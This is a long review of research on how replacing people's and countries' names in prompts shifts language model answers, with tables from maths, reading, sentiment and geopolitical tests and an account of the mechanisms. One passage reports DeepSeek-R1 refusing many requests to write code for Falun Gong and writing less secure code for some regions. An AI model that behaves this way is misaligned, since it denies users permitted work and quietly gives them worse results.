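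*Fragile Reasoning* counted changes in individual answers and found a much larger effect. It compared each original problem with a single renamed version. Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 27.3% of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 23.5% and Qwen2.5-7B on 18.2%. All three models always output the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

These rates are surprisingly high. The spread of Llama3-8B-instruct's scores in *GSM-Symbolic* implies that the model would solve one random version of a problem and fail another about 9% of the time, even though both the names and the numbers change between versions. *Fragile Reasoning* found well over twice that rate for the same model when only the names changed.

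The prompt may be part of the reason. *GSM-Symbolic* included eight worked examples before each problem, which also demonstrated the answer format. *Fragile Reasoning* used a fixed instruction to put the answer after a special marker. If a new name sometimes caused the model to omit the marker, a correct solution could count as a failure.

Another result from the same test supports this suspicion. When the researchers made changes such as "$5" to "5 dollars", Mistral-7B went from right to wrong on 63.1% of the pairs, so it must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems. But in *GSM-Symbolic*, the versions of this model released before and after it solved only 39.7% and 56.2% of GSM8K. The rates for name swaps may therefore be too high as well.

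### Renamed story characters

Names in mathematics problems are only labels, but the people in a story may appear in the model's training data. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, published in October 2026, takes its questions about mock politeness from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry at an imperial court. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving so quickly. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child isn't his.

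For both sets of new names, the researchers also replaced nicknames and any titles that contained a name, but they kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships the same. The table shows accuracy on the same 508 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.4 | 53.0 | −3.84 |
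| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | −3.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 | +0.69 |

Qwen3.8-Max answered about 49 fewer questions correctly after the renaming, too many to be explained by chance. Even if renaming changed the result for 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be only about 2.4 points. The losses of 3.5 to 3.8 points are less certain. Many of the questions come from the same scenes, so the figures are less precise than they would be with 508 unrelated questions. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score on the full benchmark, was not part of the renaming test.

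Unlike in the mathematics tests, all four scores fell. Qwen3.8-Max scored almost the same under both renamings, so its loss doesn't seem to come from one unlucky choice of names. Apparently the original names helped, and almost any new ones would have removed that help.

One possible explanation is that the original names helped the models recall the plot. The drama is based on a published novel, and people have discussed it at length. A model trained on plot summaries might recall that a character is secretly hostile before it processes her polite remark. Such background would be useful, since on a separate set of questions, giving Gemma-4-31B a short excerpt of an expert's commentary on the scene raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 85.2%.

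The size of the losses partly fits this explanation. Qwen3.8-Max lost much more than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training data. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did well on the original questions and lost no more than Qwen3-8B, which answered only 36% of them correctly. The dialogue also stayed the same, so a model that had memorized it could have recognized some scenes from the lines alone.

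Alternatively, the new names may simply have made the characters harder to keep apart. The test didn't check whether the models remembered the plot, so the results don't show which explanation is right. A tester could investigate this by asking the same kinds of questions about an unpublished script. If renaming the characters there did not lower the models' scores, that would suggest that they had relied on memory in the original test.

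If memory is the cause, the lower scores are arguably the better measure of how well the models understand mock politeness, because the original scores would partly reflect knowledge of the drama. Similarly, some systems in the older reading comprehension tests answered from facts about famous people.

Training Qwen3-8B on 338 worked explanations of scenes from the same drama, with the original characters, raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 63.4%. Changing the names did not reduce this gain. If the model had mainly learned facts about particular characters, much of the gain should have disappeared.

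### Simulated people

Researchers also use language models to play named people in simulations. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, tested whether the names affect an epidemic in an imaginary town of 100 people. Each day, ChatGPT received every person's name, age, personality and health, along with the latest infection figures, and decided whether that person should stay at home.

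In the basic version, half the people had common American men's names and half had common women's names. The researchers gave everyone a woman's name in a second version, and named 50 people Jose and 50 Maria in a third. They ran each version five times. For a given level of infection, neither change in names made a significant difference to the share of people who went out. The estimated differences were zero for the women's names and 2 percentage points for Jose and Maria.

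The test could detect some changes in wording. When the description said that a person "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" about it, the share going out fell by about 10 percentage points. A name effect that large would probably have shown up too, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The test also measured only totals for the whole town, so it would miss a new name that made one person stay at home and another go out. Infections are partly random, so people in different runs soon face different situations, and the researchers couldn't compare individual decisions directly. The paper appeared in August 2026, but its running costs date from June 2023 and it identifies the model only as ChatGPT, so the result probably describes a model from that time. Hiring and medical decisions allow a more direct test, because a tester can give the model the same case under two names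 and compare its decisions.

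## What changes when only the country name is different?

A country's name usually carries more information than a person's. If "Egypt" is changed to "China" in a text, the capital, currency, language and climate it mentions may be wrong. The grammar can change too, since some country names need "the". Lohia describes a similar problem with religious words in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022). Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" in "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church" leaves the statue in a church. Lohia's method, which also covers nationality, changes related words together and uses a grammar checker and language models to discard implausible results.

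Changing only the country name may make the text false or odd, but if the tester also changes everything connected with the country, nobody can tell which change affected the output.

A different output is also more often justified when the country changes than when a person's name does. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compared stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote about a farmer from Kansas with stories it wrote about a farmer from Kenya. The cultural details changed, as they should, but the focus of the stories also changed, and it is harder to judge whether that was justified.

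*ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* compared ChatGPT's descriptions of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked countries on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The descriptions were generally positive, but more so for the highest-ranked countries. That alone isn't good evidence of bias, because an accurate description of a country with low life expectancy will contain more bad news.

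For some questions, a model would be wrong to ignore the country. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses questions about cultural norms in 75 countries to measure how much naming the country changes the model's internal state, the list of numbers it has computed just before its answer begins. If h is the state without the country and h′ the state with it, the size of the shift is ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. A large shift isn't an error here, because norms differ between countries and the name specifies which ones apply.

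### A film sentence with no opinion in it

The clearest case of an unjustified change involves DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, describes a version fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. This version classifies 91.3% of the standard development set correctly. But when the input is "This film was filmed in" followed by a country, it assigns "positive" a probability of 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan.

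The two sentences differ only in the country name. Both are grammatical and plausible, and neither expresses an opinion. A grim subject doesn't make a review negative, even though films shot in Afghanistan may more often be about war.

The country matters so much partly because the sentence contains no other evidence. On the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), France gets 2.1 and Afghanistan gets −2.4, a difference of 4.5. If the country had the same effect in every sentence, a rave review that scored 0.999 with France would still score 0.91 with Afghanistan, but a milder one would drop from 0.95 to 0.17. The real effect probably varies between sentences, but Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern with celebrities' names, which had the most influence on comments with few other signs of toxicity.

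Aurélien Géron mapped the classifier's scores for countries around the world. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?*, India scored highest. Some machine-learning professionals responded that the classifier needed a neutral label, which would suit the sentence better than either existing label.

A classifier with a neutral label can still give different answers for different countries, though. *Sentiment bias towards countries*, a notebook for the Malay-language software library Malaya, tests the same sentence in Malay on a BERT classifier with three labels. The classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.93 when the country was Malaysia, and "neutral" a probability of 0.90 when it was Israel.

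Larger models can have the same problem. Choczyńska tested GPT-4o-mini on Polish economic news headlines and found that its sentiment scores for the same sentence varied consistently with the country mentioned. Some of these differences may be reasonable. Inflation of 10% would be alarming in Switzerland and a relief in Argentina, so a score difference on a headline is weaker evidence of bias than one on the film sentence.

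### African names in reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, the answer should come from the passage, so a swap can be fair even if it makes the passage false. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) used SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. They replaced countries, cities, other locations, nationalities, organizations and people with African ones from Wikidata, changing the passage, question, answer and title together. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered exactly right.

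| Model | Original names | African names | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 88.07 | 84.14 | 3.93 |
| DeBERTa-base | 83.84 | 80.32 | 3.52 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.08 | 81.60 | 3.48 |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.35 | 78.05 | 2.30 |
| BERT-large | 80.83 | 79.29 | 1.54 |
| BERT-base | 75.57 | 74.42 | 1.15 |

In Siro and Ajayi's figures, the large version of each model lost slightly more accuracy than the small version, although it remained more accurate. This contradicts their conclusion that large models are less affected.

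Country names seem to account for little of the loss. When Siro and Ajayi kept the country names and replaced everything else, BERT-large scored 79.57, 0.28 points higher than when they replaced the countries too. Keeping the organizations instead raised the score by 1.32 points. Keeping the cities lowered it by 0.75 points, though this should have made the test easier, so differences of less than a point may just reflect which names the program happened to draw.

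Scores also changed more within each type of question than they did overall. BERT-large's score fell from 79.41 to 71.50 on questions with an answer in the passage and rose from 82.25 to 87.06 on questions without one. With unfamiliar names, the model apparently became more likely to respond that there was no answer, which lowered its score on the first type and raised it on the second. A test that included only answerable questions would have shown a loss of about 8 points.

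Swapping country names can introduce factual errors. One original passage says that the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. In the rewritten version, the Aremu gave their name to Nairobi, "a region in Nigeria", but Nairobi is in Kenya. A reader can still answer questions from the new passage, but without the clue that the resemblance between "Norman" and "Normandy" provided.

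### Exchanging the countries' labels

Political judgements are harder to test, because people disagree about the right answer. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, avoided this problem by checking whether models changed their judgement when the country labels changed. They collected 109 historical events, each involving two of four countries: the USA, the UK, the USSR and China. For each event, a model received a neutral description and an account from each country's point of view. It then had to choose one account, call both incorrect or misleading, or call both equally correct.

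In one version of the test, each account carried the correct country's label. In another, the researchers swapped the labels, so the American account of a dispute with China was labeled as China's position and the Chinese account as America's.

Suppose that, with the correct labels, a model chooses the American account for 70 events out of 100, the Chinese account for 20, and "both incorrect" for 10. If its choices depend only on the conduct described, it should choose the same accounts after the labels are swapped, so it will choose the account labelled China 70 times. If they depend only on the label, it should still choose the account labelled USA 70 times, although that account now gives China's side. In both cases, it should still answer "both incorrect" 10 times.

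The table shows the percentage of each answer for the 14 events between the USA and China.

| Model | Labels | USA | China | Both incorrect | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Correct | 71.4 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Exchanged | 26.2 | 31.0 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Correct | 23.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exchanged | 7.1 | 14.3 | 66.7 | 11.9 |
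| Llama 4 Maverick | Correct | 38.1 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Exchanged | 19.0 | 4.8 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| GigaChat-Max | Correct | 14.3 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 61.9 |
| GigaChat-Max | Exchanged | 14.3 | 42.9 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

None of the four models behaved as either rule predicts. GPT-4o-mini had strongly favoured the USA, but after the swap it chose the two countries about equally often and rejected both accounts 43% of the time. Qwen and Llama rejected both accounts in most cases, and Llama did so 71% to 79% of the time for each of the six pairs of countries. GigaChat, a Russian model, mostly stopped calling the accounts equally correct and chose China more often.

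The models may have been confused, as Salnikov and colleagues suggest, but "both incorrect or misleading" is a sensible answer to this prompt because the accounts themselves often name the countries. The American account of the Greek Civil War, for example, begins "The United States provided crucial support to the Greek government". Labeling that account Soviet misrepresents the USSR's position, and a careful reader might object. Exchanging only the labels therefore breaks the rule that a swap must reach every mention. A cleaner test would use an invented dispute that no model could recognize, remove the country names from both accounts, and then exchange the labels.

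The results are also ambiguous because Salnikov and colleagues don't say whether "China" after the exchange means the account labelled China or the one that gives China's side. This matters most in another experiment, where they told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot. GigaChat chose China 100% of the time with both the correct and the exchanged labels. Depending on what "China" means after the exchange, it either followed the label every time or ignored it every time.

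Adding the *correct* labels is a simpler change, because it makes nothing false. Without labels, GigaChat chose the American account 71.4% of the time and called the two equally correct 14.3% of the time. With labels, it chose the American account only 14.3% of the time, and "equally correct" rose to 61.9%. For Llama, "equally correct" fell from 42.9% to 21.4%. The models answered each question three times with randomness turned up, and the researchers didn't measure how much the results vary by chance, but GigaChat's shift is too big to dismiss as noise. Naming the countries can evidently change a model's judgement a lot, and the direction can differ between models.

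### School mathematics in other cultures

Two studies changed the American setting of GSM8K's school mathematics problems but kept the numbers the same. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adapted 1,198 problems to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, and tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model tried each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right.

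The table gives results for nine of the models. The last column shows the number of countries with a significant difference at the 5% level under McNemar's test.

| Model | Smallest drop in points | Largest drop in points | Countries with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral Saba | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5 of 6 |
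| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1 of 6 |

All 14 models did worse on all six versions, and 51 of the 84 drops were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance. Many more individual answers changed than the average drops show. On the Somali version, Llama 3.1 8B failed 185 problems that it had solved in the original and solved 114 that it had failed, so a quarter of its results changed for a net loss of 5.9 points. Some of those changes must be noise, because the models sampled their answers at random.

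The scoring rule probably makes the drops look larger. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem on each try, it gets all three tries right 86% of the time. With a 94% chance, this falls to 83%, so a loss of one percentage point per try becomes a loss of almost three.

Karim and colleagues replaced 54 kinds of word, but none were country names, so the country's name can't be the cause. The most common kinds replaced were people's names, which appear in 87% of the problems, and currency signs, which appear in 32%. They also replaced words for foods, shops, family members and animals. In one problem about filling a pool, GPT-4o handled a price of $.1 correctly but read "HTG .1", in Haitian gourdes, as 1 gourde. Claude 3.5 Sonnet miscounted the legs in a pet shop because of a gap in its vocabulary. It interpreted *gorgor*, a Somali word that had replaced "bird", as "giraffe".

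Some replacements arguably changed the right answer. In the original, a man treats his wife to an anniversary getaway, so they need two plane tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, a woman gives the getaway to her father-in-law, and GPT-4o counted one ticket. Karim and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with non-Western family terms, but many people would also assume that the father-in-law was travelling without her.

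Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, adapted all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set for India, China, Japan, Korea and a mixture of African countries. They tested six open models with five prompt styles. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most accurate, lost 0.8 to 4.0 points when the prompt included a worked example, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or did both. These drops are similar to those Karim and colleagues found.

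The biggest reported drop was 13 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the African version, averaged over the five prompt styles, but most of it comes from a single score. With one style, the model fell from 77.0% to 33.2%, while its scores for the other four regions stayed between 72.6% and 74.1%. Without that style, the average drop is 5 points. Many of this model's drops were significant under McNemar's test, but the test doesn't distinguish mathematical errors from answers in the wrong format. Format seems to matter here, since Qwen2.5-72B solved 52% of the original problems with the plainest prompt and 94% when the researchers added one example.

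The results weren't all losses. Gemma-3-27B did better on average with the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than with the American one.

Neither study includes a version with *new American* names, foods and shops. The original problems may have been in the models' training data, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge. If so, any rewriting could lower the score, whichever country the new version is set in. In *GSM-Symbolic*, new names alone hardly changed the average, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the other replacements might.

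### Code and structured output

Computer code is a better test of the country's effect alone, because a bank needs secure software wherever it is. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and varied a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for and where they were, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model's code had vulnerabilities 19% of the time with no such phrase, and severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

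This comparison adds both a place and a type of customer, so it isn't a pure swap. The natural comparison would be the same control system in the USA and in Tibet. CrowdStrike did try "based in the USA", but the report doesn't give the figure. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked a particularly bad result.

That suspicion has some basis. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 answers for each, five to each of the 50 tasks. If the answers were independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% would be about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but chance could easily produce a gap that large somewhere among 120 comparisons with the baseline.

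CrowdStrike reports significant increases for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet and the Uyghurs, but doesn't give the other rates. Its result on refusals is much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) found a weaker effect in a test that only added the country's name. Five models produced structured descriptions of 14 cases involving particular cultures, with and without the country named. Naming the country barely changed how well the meaning matched the reference; the largest change was a drop of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with the reference's structure fell for four of the five models, including a drop of 0.144 for Qwen. The differences were concentrated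 in four of the 14 cases. Each model described each case only once per condition, so a second run might have given a different result.

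## Why can a name alter parts of the output it has no bearing on?

In the sentence about tourism, the verb that the grammar corrector changed was five tokens away from the new country names. BERT's design allows names to affect words at that distance. BERT and most later language models are *transformers*, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly recompute that list using the other tokens in the text.

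### From a name to a changed verb

A program called a *tokenizer* first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Emily can be a single token, while Emilee becomes "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*). The split also depends on the model. BERT has one token for Nancy, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 use "N" and "ancy" (An and Rudinger, 2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*).

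The model then looks up a *vector* for each token, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard BERT). Training has adjusted these numbers, so tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. BERT also adds a vector for each token's position. If the new name has one more token than the old one, every later word shifts by one position and gets slightly different numbers.

In each layer of the network, a step called *attention* mixes the vectors. To update the vector for "relies", the model gives every token j in the text a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

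wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

It then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ to the vector for "relies", where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j.

The name can affect the verb in two ways here. Its own vector is part of the sum, and its score changes the weights of all the other words. Suppose that "economy" has a score of 2, while the country name and "tourism" have scores of 0. "Economy" gets 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each. If a new country name has a score of 1, its weight rises to 24% and the weight of "economy" falls to 67%, although "economy" itself hasn't changed. (These numbers are invented, and a real sentence has more words.)

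The standard BERT does this in 12 layers, with 12 sets of weights in each. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2, work in much the same way, except that each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a name can affect only what comes after it.

The model turns the final vectors into probabilities, and the corrector makes the most probable edit. Suppose a new name lowers the log-odds of leaving "relies" alone by 0.4. If the log-odds were 3, the probability drops from 95% to 93% and the output stays the same. If they were 0.2, it drops from 55% to 45% and the corrector changes the verb.

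The decision about "relies" may well have been close, because the learner had misspelled the subject as "econmoy" and the plural "countries" came shortly before it. Most of the other sentences about countries produced the same output with every name, as one would expect if those decisions were less close.

So an irrelevant name can easily change a verb. It is harder to explain why only some names do this, and researchers have tested several possible reasons.

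### Misleading pieces

Some pieces of names are also ordinary words. BERT splits Tobey into "To" and "bey", and Injuin into "In" and "juin". *What's in a Name?* suggests that BERT has trouble distinguishing these first pieces from the prepositions "to" and "in". That would explain why the corrector deleted "Injuin" from the sentence about Injuin Joe, the way it might delete an unnecessary "in".

If splitting were a general cause of errors, systems should do worse on names with more tokens. The same researchers found no significant difference in grammar correction scores between names of one, two, and three or more tokens. Goodarzi and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XL on 600 names of one to five tokens and found no relationship between token count and accuracy on any of their six tasks.

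These tests measure only the number of tokens in a name, so they don't rule out the problem with Tobey, which has two tokens like many harmless names. A better test would compare names that begin with a common word like "To" with other names that have the same number of tokens. But few names have this problem, so it probably explains only a small part of the instability.

The number of pieces a word is split into may matter so little because early layers seem to put the pieces back together, a process called *detokenization*. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), attention first gathers the pieces, and then the feed-forward part of the network, which processes each position separately, retrieves a representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes these stored representations as an "inner lexicon".

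Researchers have found evidence of this process in several models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier discovery of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the model receives as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) examined two Llama models' vectors for the last token of split words and of names such as Neil Young. Information about the individual tokens disappeared from these vectors within the early layers, which suggests that the models had merged the tokens into one unit.

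A model may have an entry in its inner lexicon for Neil Young, but it is unlikely to have one for Bujalski or Rabaut. If it can't fully merge the pieces of an unfamiliar name, the separate pieces may keep influencing nearby words. The token counts can't show whether this happens, because a familiar name and an unfamiliar one can have the same number of pieces.

### Pretraining on whole names

BERT's original training, in which it learned to fill in hidden tokens, is another possible cause. If a name has several tokens, training may hide only one, so BERT can fill the gap from the rest of the name and learns little about how the whole name relates to the sentence. SpanBERT, a later variant, learned to fill in whole stretches of text instead. If hiding single tokens caused the instability, SpanBERT should be much more stable.

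*What's in a Name?* ran the best-case and worst-case test on both models.

| Task | Model | Original | Worst case | Best case | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | BERT | 76.47 | 60.91 | 87.85 | 12.86% |
| Coreference resolution | SpanBERT | 76.71 | 62.37 | 86.76 | 16.19% |
| Paraphrase detection | BERT | 84.82 | 79.90 | 90.03 | 86.8% |
| Paraphrase detection | SpanBERT | 86.80 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 89.9% |

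SpanBERT kept the same groups of expressions in 34 of the 210 coreference documents, compared with 27 for BERT, a difference that could easily be chance. With SpanBERT, the gap between the worst and best cases also narrowed by two or three points on each task, but most of it remained. Pretraining on single tokens is therefore not the main cause, at least on these two tasks. The researchers couldn't train a SpanBERT grammar corrector because the released model didn't work with their system.

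### Rare names and surprising prompts

Two studies found little evidence that models do worse with rarer names. *What's in a Name?* plotted the paraphrase detector's score for each company against how often the company appeared in the task's training data and found no strong relationship. The detector did better with Goldman, which appeared in only four training pairs, and Facebook, which appeared in none, than with Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30. Goodarzi and colleagues sorted first names into five equal groups by frequency and found no link between frequency and accuracy.

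Neither test measured how often a name occurs in the model's pretraining text, which probably matters more. *What's in a Name?* suggests that BERT's pretraining explains the result for Facebook. Goodarzi and colleagues took their name frequencies from a list based on mortgage applications, but a name can be rare among people and common in text. In figures that Shwartz and colleagues collected, Hillary ranked 788th among names in the 1990 US census, but the media mentioned Hillary Clinton about 374,000 times. Robert ranked third, but Robert Mueller had fewer mentions, about 322,000.

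Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined how often names occur in the original training text of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They found that the vector for a rare name varies less from one context to another than the vector for a common name. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across contexts was as strong as −0.763. They conclude that the models' representations of uncommon names reflect the few contexts in which those names occurred in training, and depend too little on the current context.

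They also reported that rare names undergo more processing between layers, but Wolfe (2022) withdrew the evidence in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*. The program had mistakenly transposed a table of numbers, and the correlation was no longer significant after the correction. The result about contexts used a different measure, and it shows that frequency affects a name's vector but not that rare names cause more errors.

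The problem could also be the model's surprise at the whole prompt rather than the rarity of the name. Researchers measure this as *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

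Goodarzi and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as perplexity rose, because earlier research had found this for whole prompts, but it did so on only some of their tasks. On one of the bAbI story tasks, GPT-J's accuracy had a correlation of −0.23 with perplexity when the names changed in both the worked examples and the question. The correlation was statistically significant, but perplexity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. When only the names in the worked examples changed, the correlation was −0.09.

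### The search for names that do harm everywhere

A name's token count and frequency are the same in every sentence, so they could predict errors well only if some names hurt performance in most sentences. *What's in a Name?* searched about 5,000 first names and found hardly any sign of such names in grammar correction.

Trying every name in every training sentence would have taken too long, so the search worked in rounds. Each round sampled names and sentences, put each name into the sentences, and counted how many corrections got worse and how many got better. The search then updated its estimate of how harmful each name was, and sampled the names with the highest estimates more often in later rounds.

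Each estimate was a beta distribution, a way of describing uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, α and β, both started at 1. If a name made the corrections worse in 20% of the B sentences in a round and better in 10%, the net harm was 10%, so the program added 0.1B to α and 0.9B to β. This moved the estimated harm, α/(α + β), towards 0.1.

The ten worst candidates caused a small loss on the essays used for the search, but even that was probably mostly luck, since it almost vanished on new essays. The ten highest of 5,000 random numbers average a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so random variation between names with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points could produce a loss of 1 to 1.5 points.

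The log-odds of a right answer for text t with name n can be written as

aₜ + bₙ + cₜₙ

where aₜ is how easy the text is, bₙ is the overall effect of the name, and cₜₙ is the effect of that name in that particular text. The search suggests that bₙ is close to zero for nearly every first name. But the worst names for each sentence lowered the score by 14 points, so cₜₙ must sometimes be large. In other words, the harm comes from an interaction between the name and the sentence.

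This also explains why a name's token count and frequency predicted so little. Both are the same in every sentence, so they can predict bₙ but not cₜₙ, and in grammar correction there was hardly any bₙ to predict.

In the name-recognition test, by contrast, a name like Trinity Washington caused trouble throughout the news articles, so its bₙ there must have been large. Goodarzi and colleagues found an intermediate case, in which some names had a fairly consistent effect within one task but the opposite effect in another. Armida, for instance, lowered accuracy by about one point on one set of bAbI stories and raised it by eight on another. These stories follow a small number of templates, so a name that suits one story will suit many others, and the interaction between name and story can look like a property of the name.

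### What models associate with a name

A name could alter unrelated parts of the output because of what the model has learned about that name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) had BERT complete sentences about the native language of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

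To measure how much BERT relied on such clues, they took a standard set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions and removed those whose answers could be guessed from the name. They first removed questions whose answer is part of the name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. For questions about people, they then prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of the person's name was common. If the right answer was among its top three predictions for either part, they removed the question. The score fell further to 20.2%.

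Removing the questions BERT can guess is bound to lower its score, but the remaining questions were not much harder for a system that had the facts without the spelling of the name. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that received a vector for the person or thing, derived from Wikipedia, in place of the name's tokens. It scored 29.1% on all the questions and 28.2% on the reduced set. Most of the drop in BERT's score came from names that contain the answer, and only about two points came from what people's names suggest about their origins.

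Models also associate first names with particular people. Shwartz and colleagues had GPT-2 XL write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and did the same for many other first names. They removed the names and trained a classifier to tell which of two names a text was about. Its average F-score across all names was 55 out of 100, not much better than guessing, but it was 92 for Donald and 97 for Bernie.

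The continuations for Donald were also unusually negative, with an average score of 0.55 compared with 0.33 for all names. But fame doesn't explain every such difference, since the continuations for Alice were even more negative, at 0.62.

These associations depend on the training text. GPT-2 XL supplied the surname of someone often in the news 62% of the time when a prompt mentioned a CNN report and ended with that person's first name. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so only 7% of the time. A model might therefore respond differently to Donald and Ronald because of what people have written about one particular Donald, even though both names are familiar and almost equally long.

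An and Rudinger found that token count can matter too, which seems to conflict with the earlier tests. They fine-tuned BERT on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and put 686 first names into them. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. For example, it chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" when the person's name was Nichelle. Doing this for 736 words gave each name a profile of the errors it caused.

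They then tested whether these profiles reveal how many tokens a name has. They took names from two groups, averaged three random profiles from each group into a reference profile, and assigned every name to the group with the closer reference profile. If token count made no difference, about half the assignments would be right. Almost all were right, even when the names in the two groups were associated with the same gender and ethnicity. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

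This is consistent with the earlier results, because two names can cause the same number of errors in different places. The earlier tests compared the number of errors, while An and Rudinger compared which errors each name caused. The profiles also come from millions of questions, so they can reveal differences far too small to affect an ordinary test score.

The token-count effect could partly be a frequency effect, since common names are more likely to have a token of their own. An and Rudinger didn't separate the two effects. They found that further training on questions with an even mix of names hardly helped, which suggests the differences mostly came from pretraining.

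### Names with and without their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei tried to isolate the effect of splitting names in newer models with a method called NameTrace. They began with 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, and 12 tokenizers. Some of the tokenizers treat names identically, so there were only eight different patterns. Only 23,095 of the names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names per tokenizer ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya. These counts include unusual forms, such as names in lower case, so a tokenizer may still split some of the names in ordinary text.

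They then made 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in all three main models, and the other was two or three tokens. The two names were associated with the same gender and ethnic group, and were similar in length and in frequency among voters. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

In each test, the model received a name and a description of, say, a job applicant, followed by an unfinished sentence asking for one adjective about the person. The researchers did not wait for the answer. They took the model's numbers at an intermediate layer and converted them into probabilities for a list of adjectives. Each name's score was

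S = Σₐ P(a) × w(a)

where P(a) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is a weight for how strongly it expresses the quality in question. For a fellowship applicant, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13.

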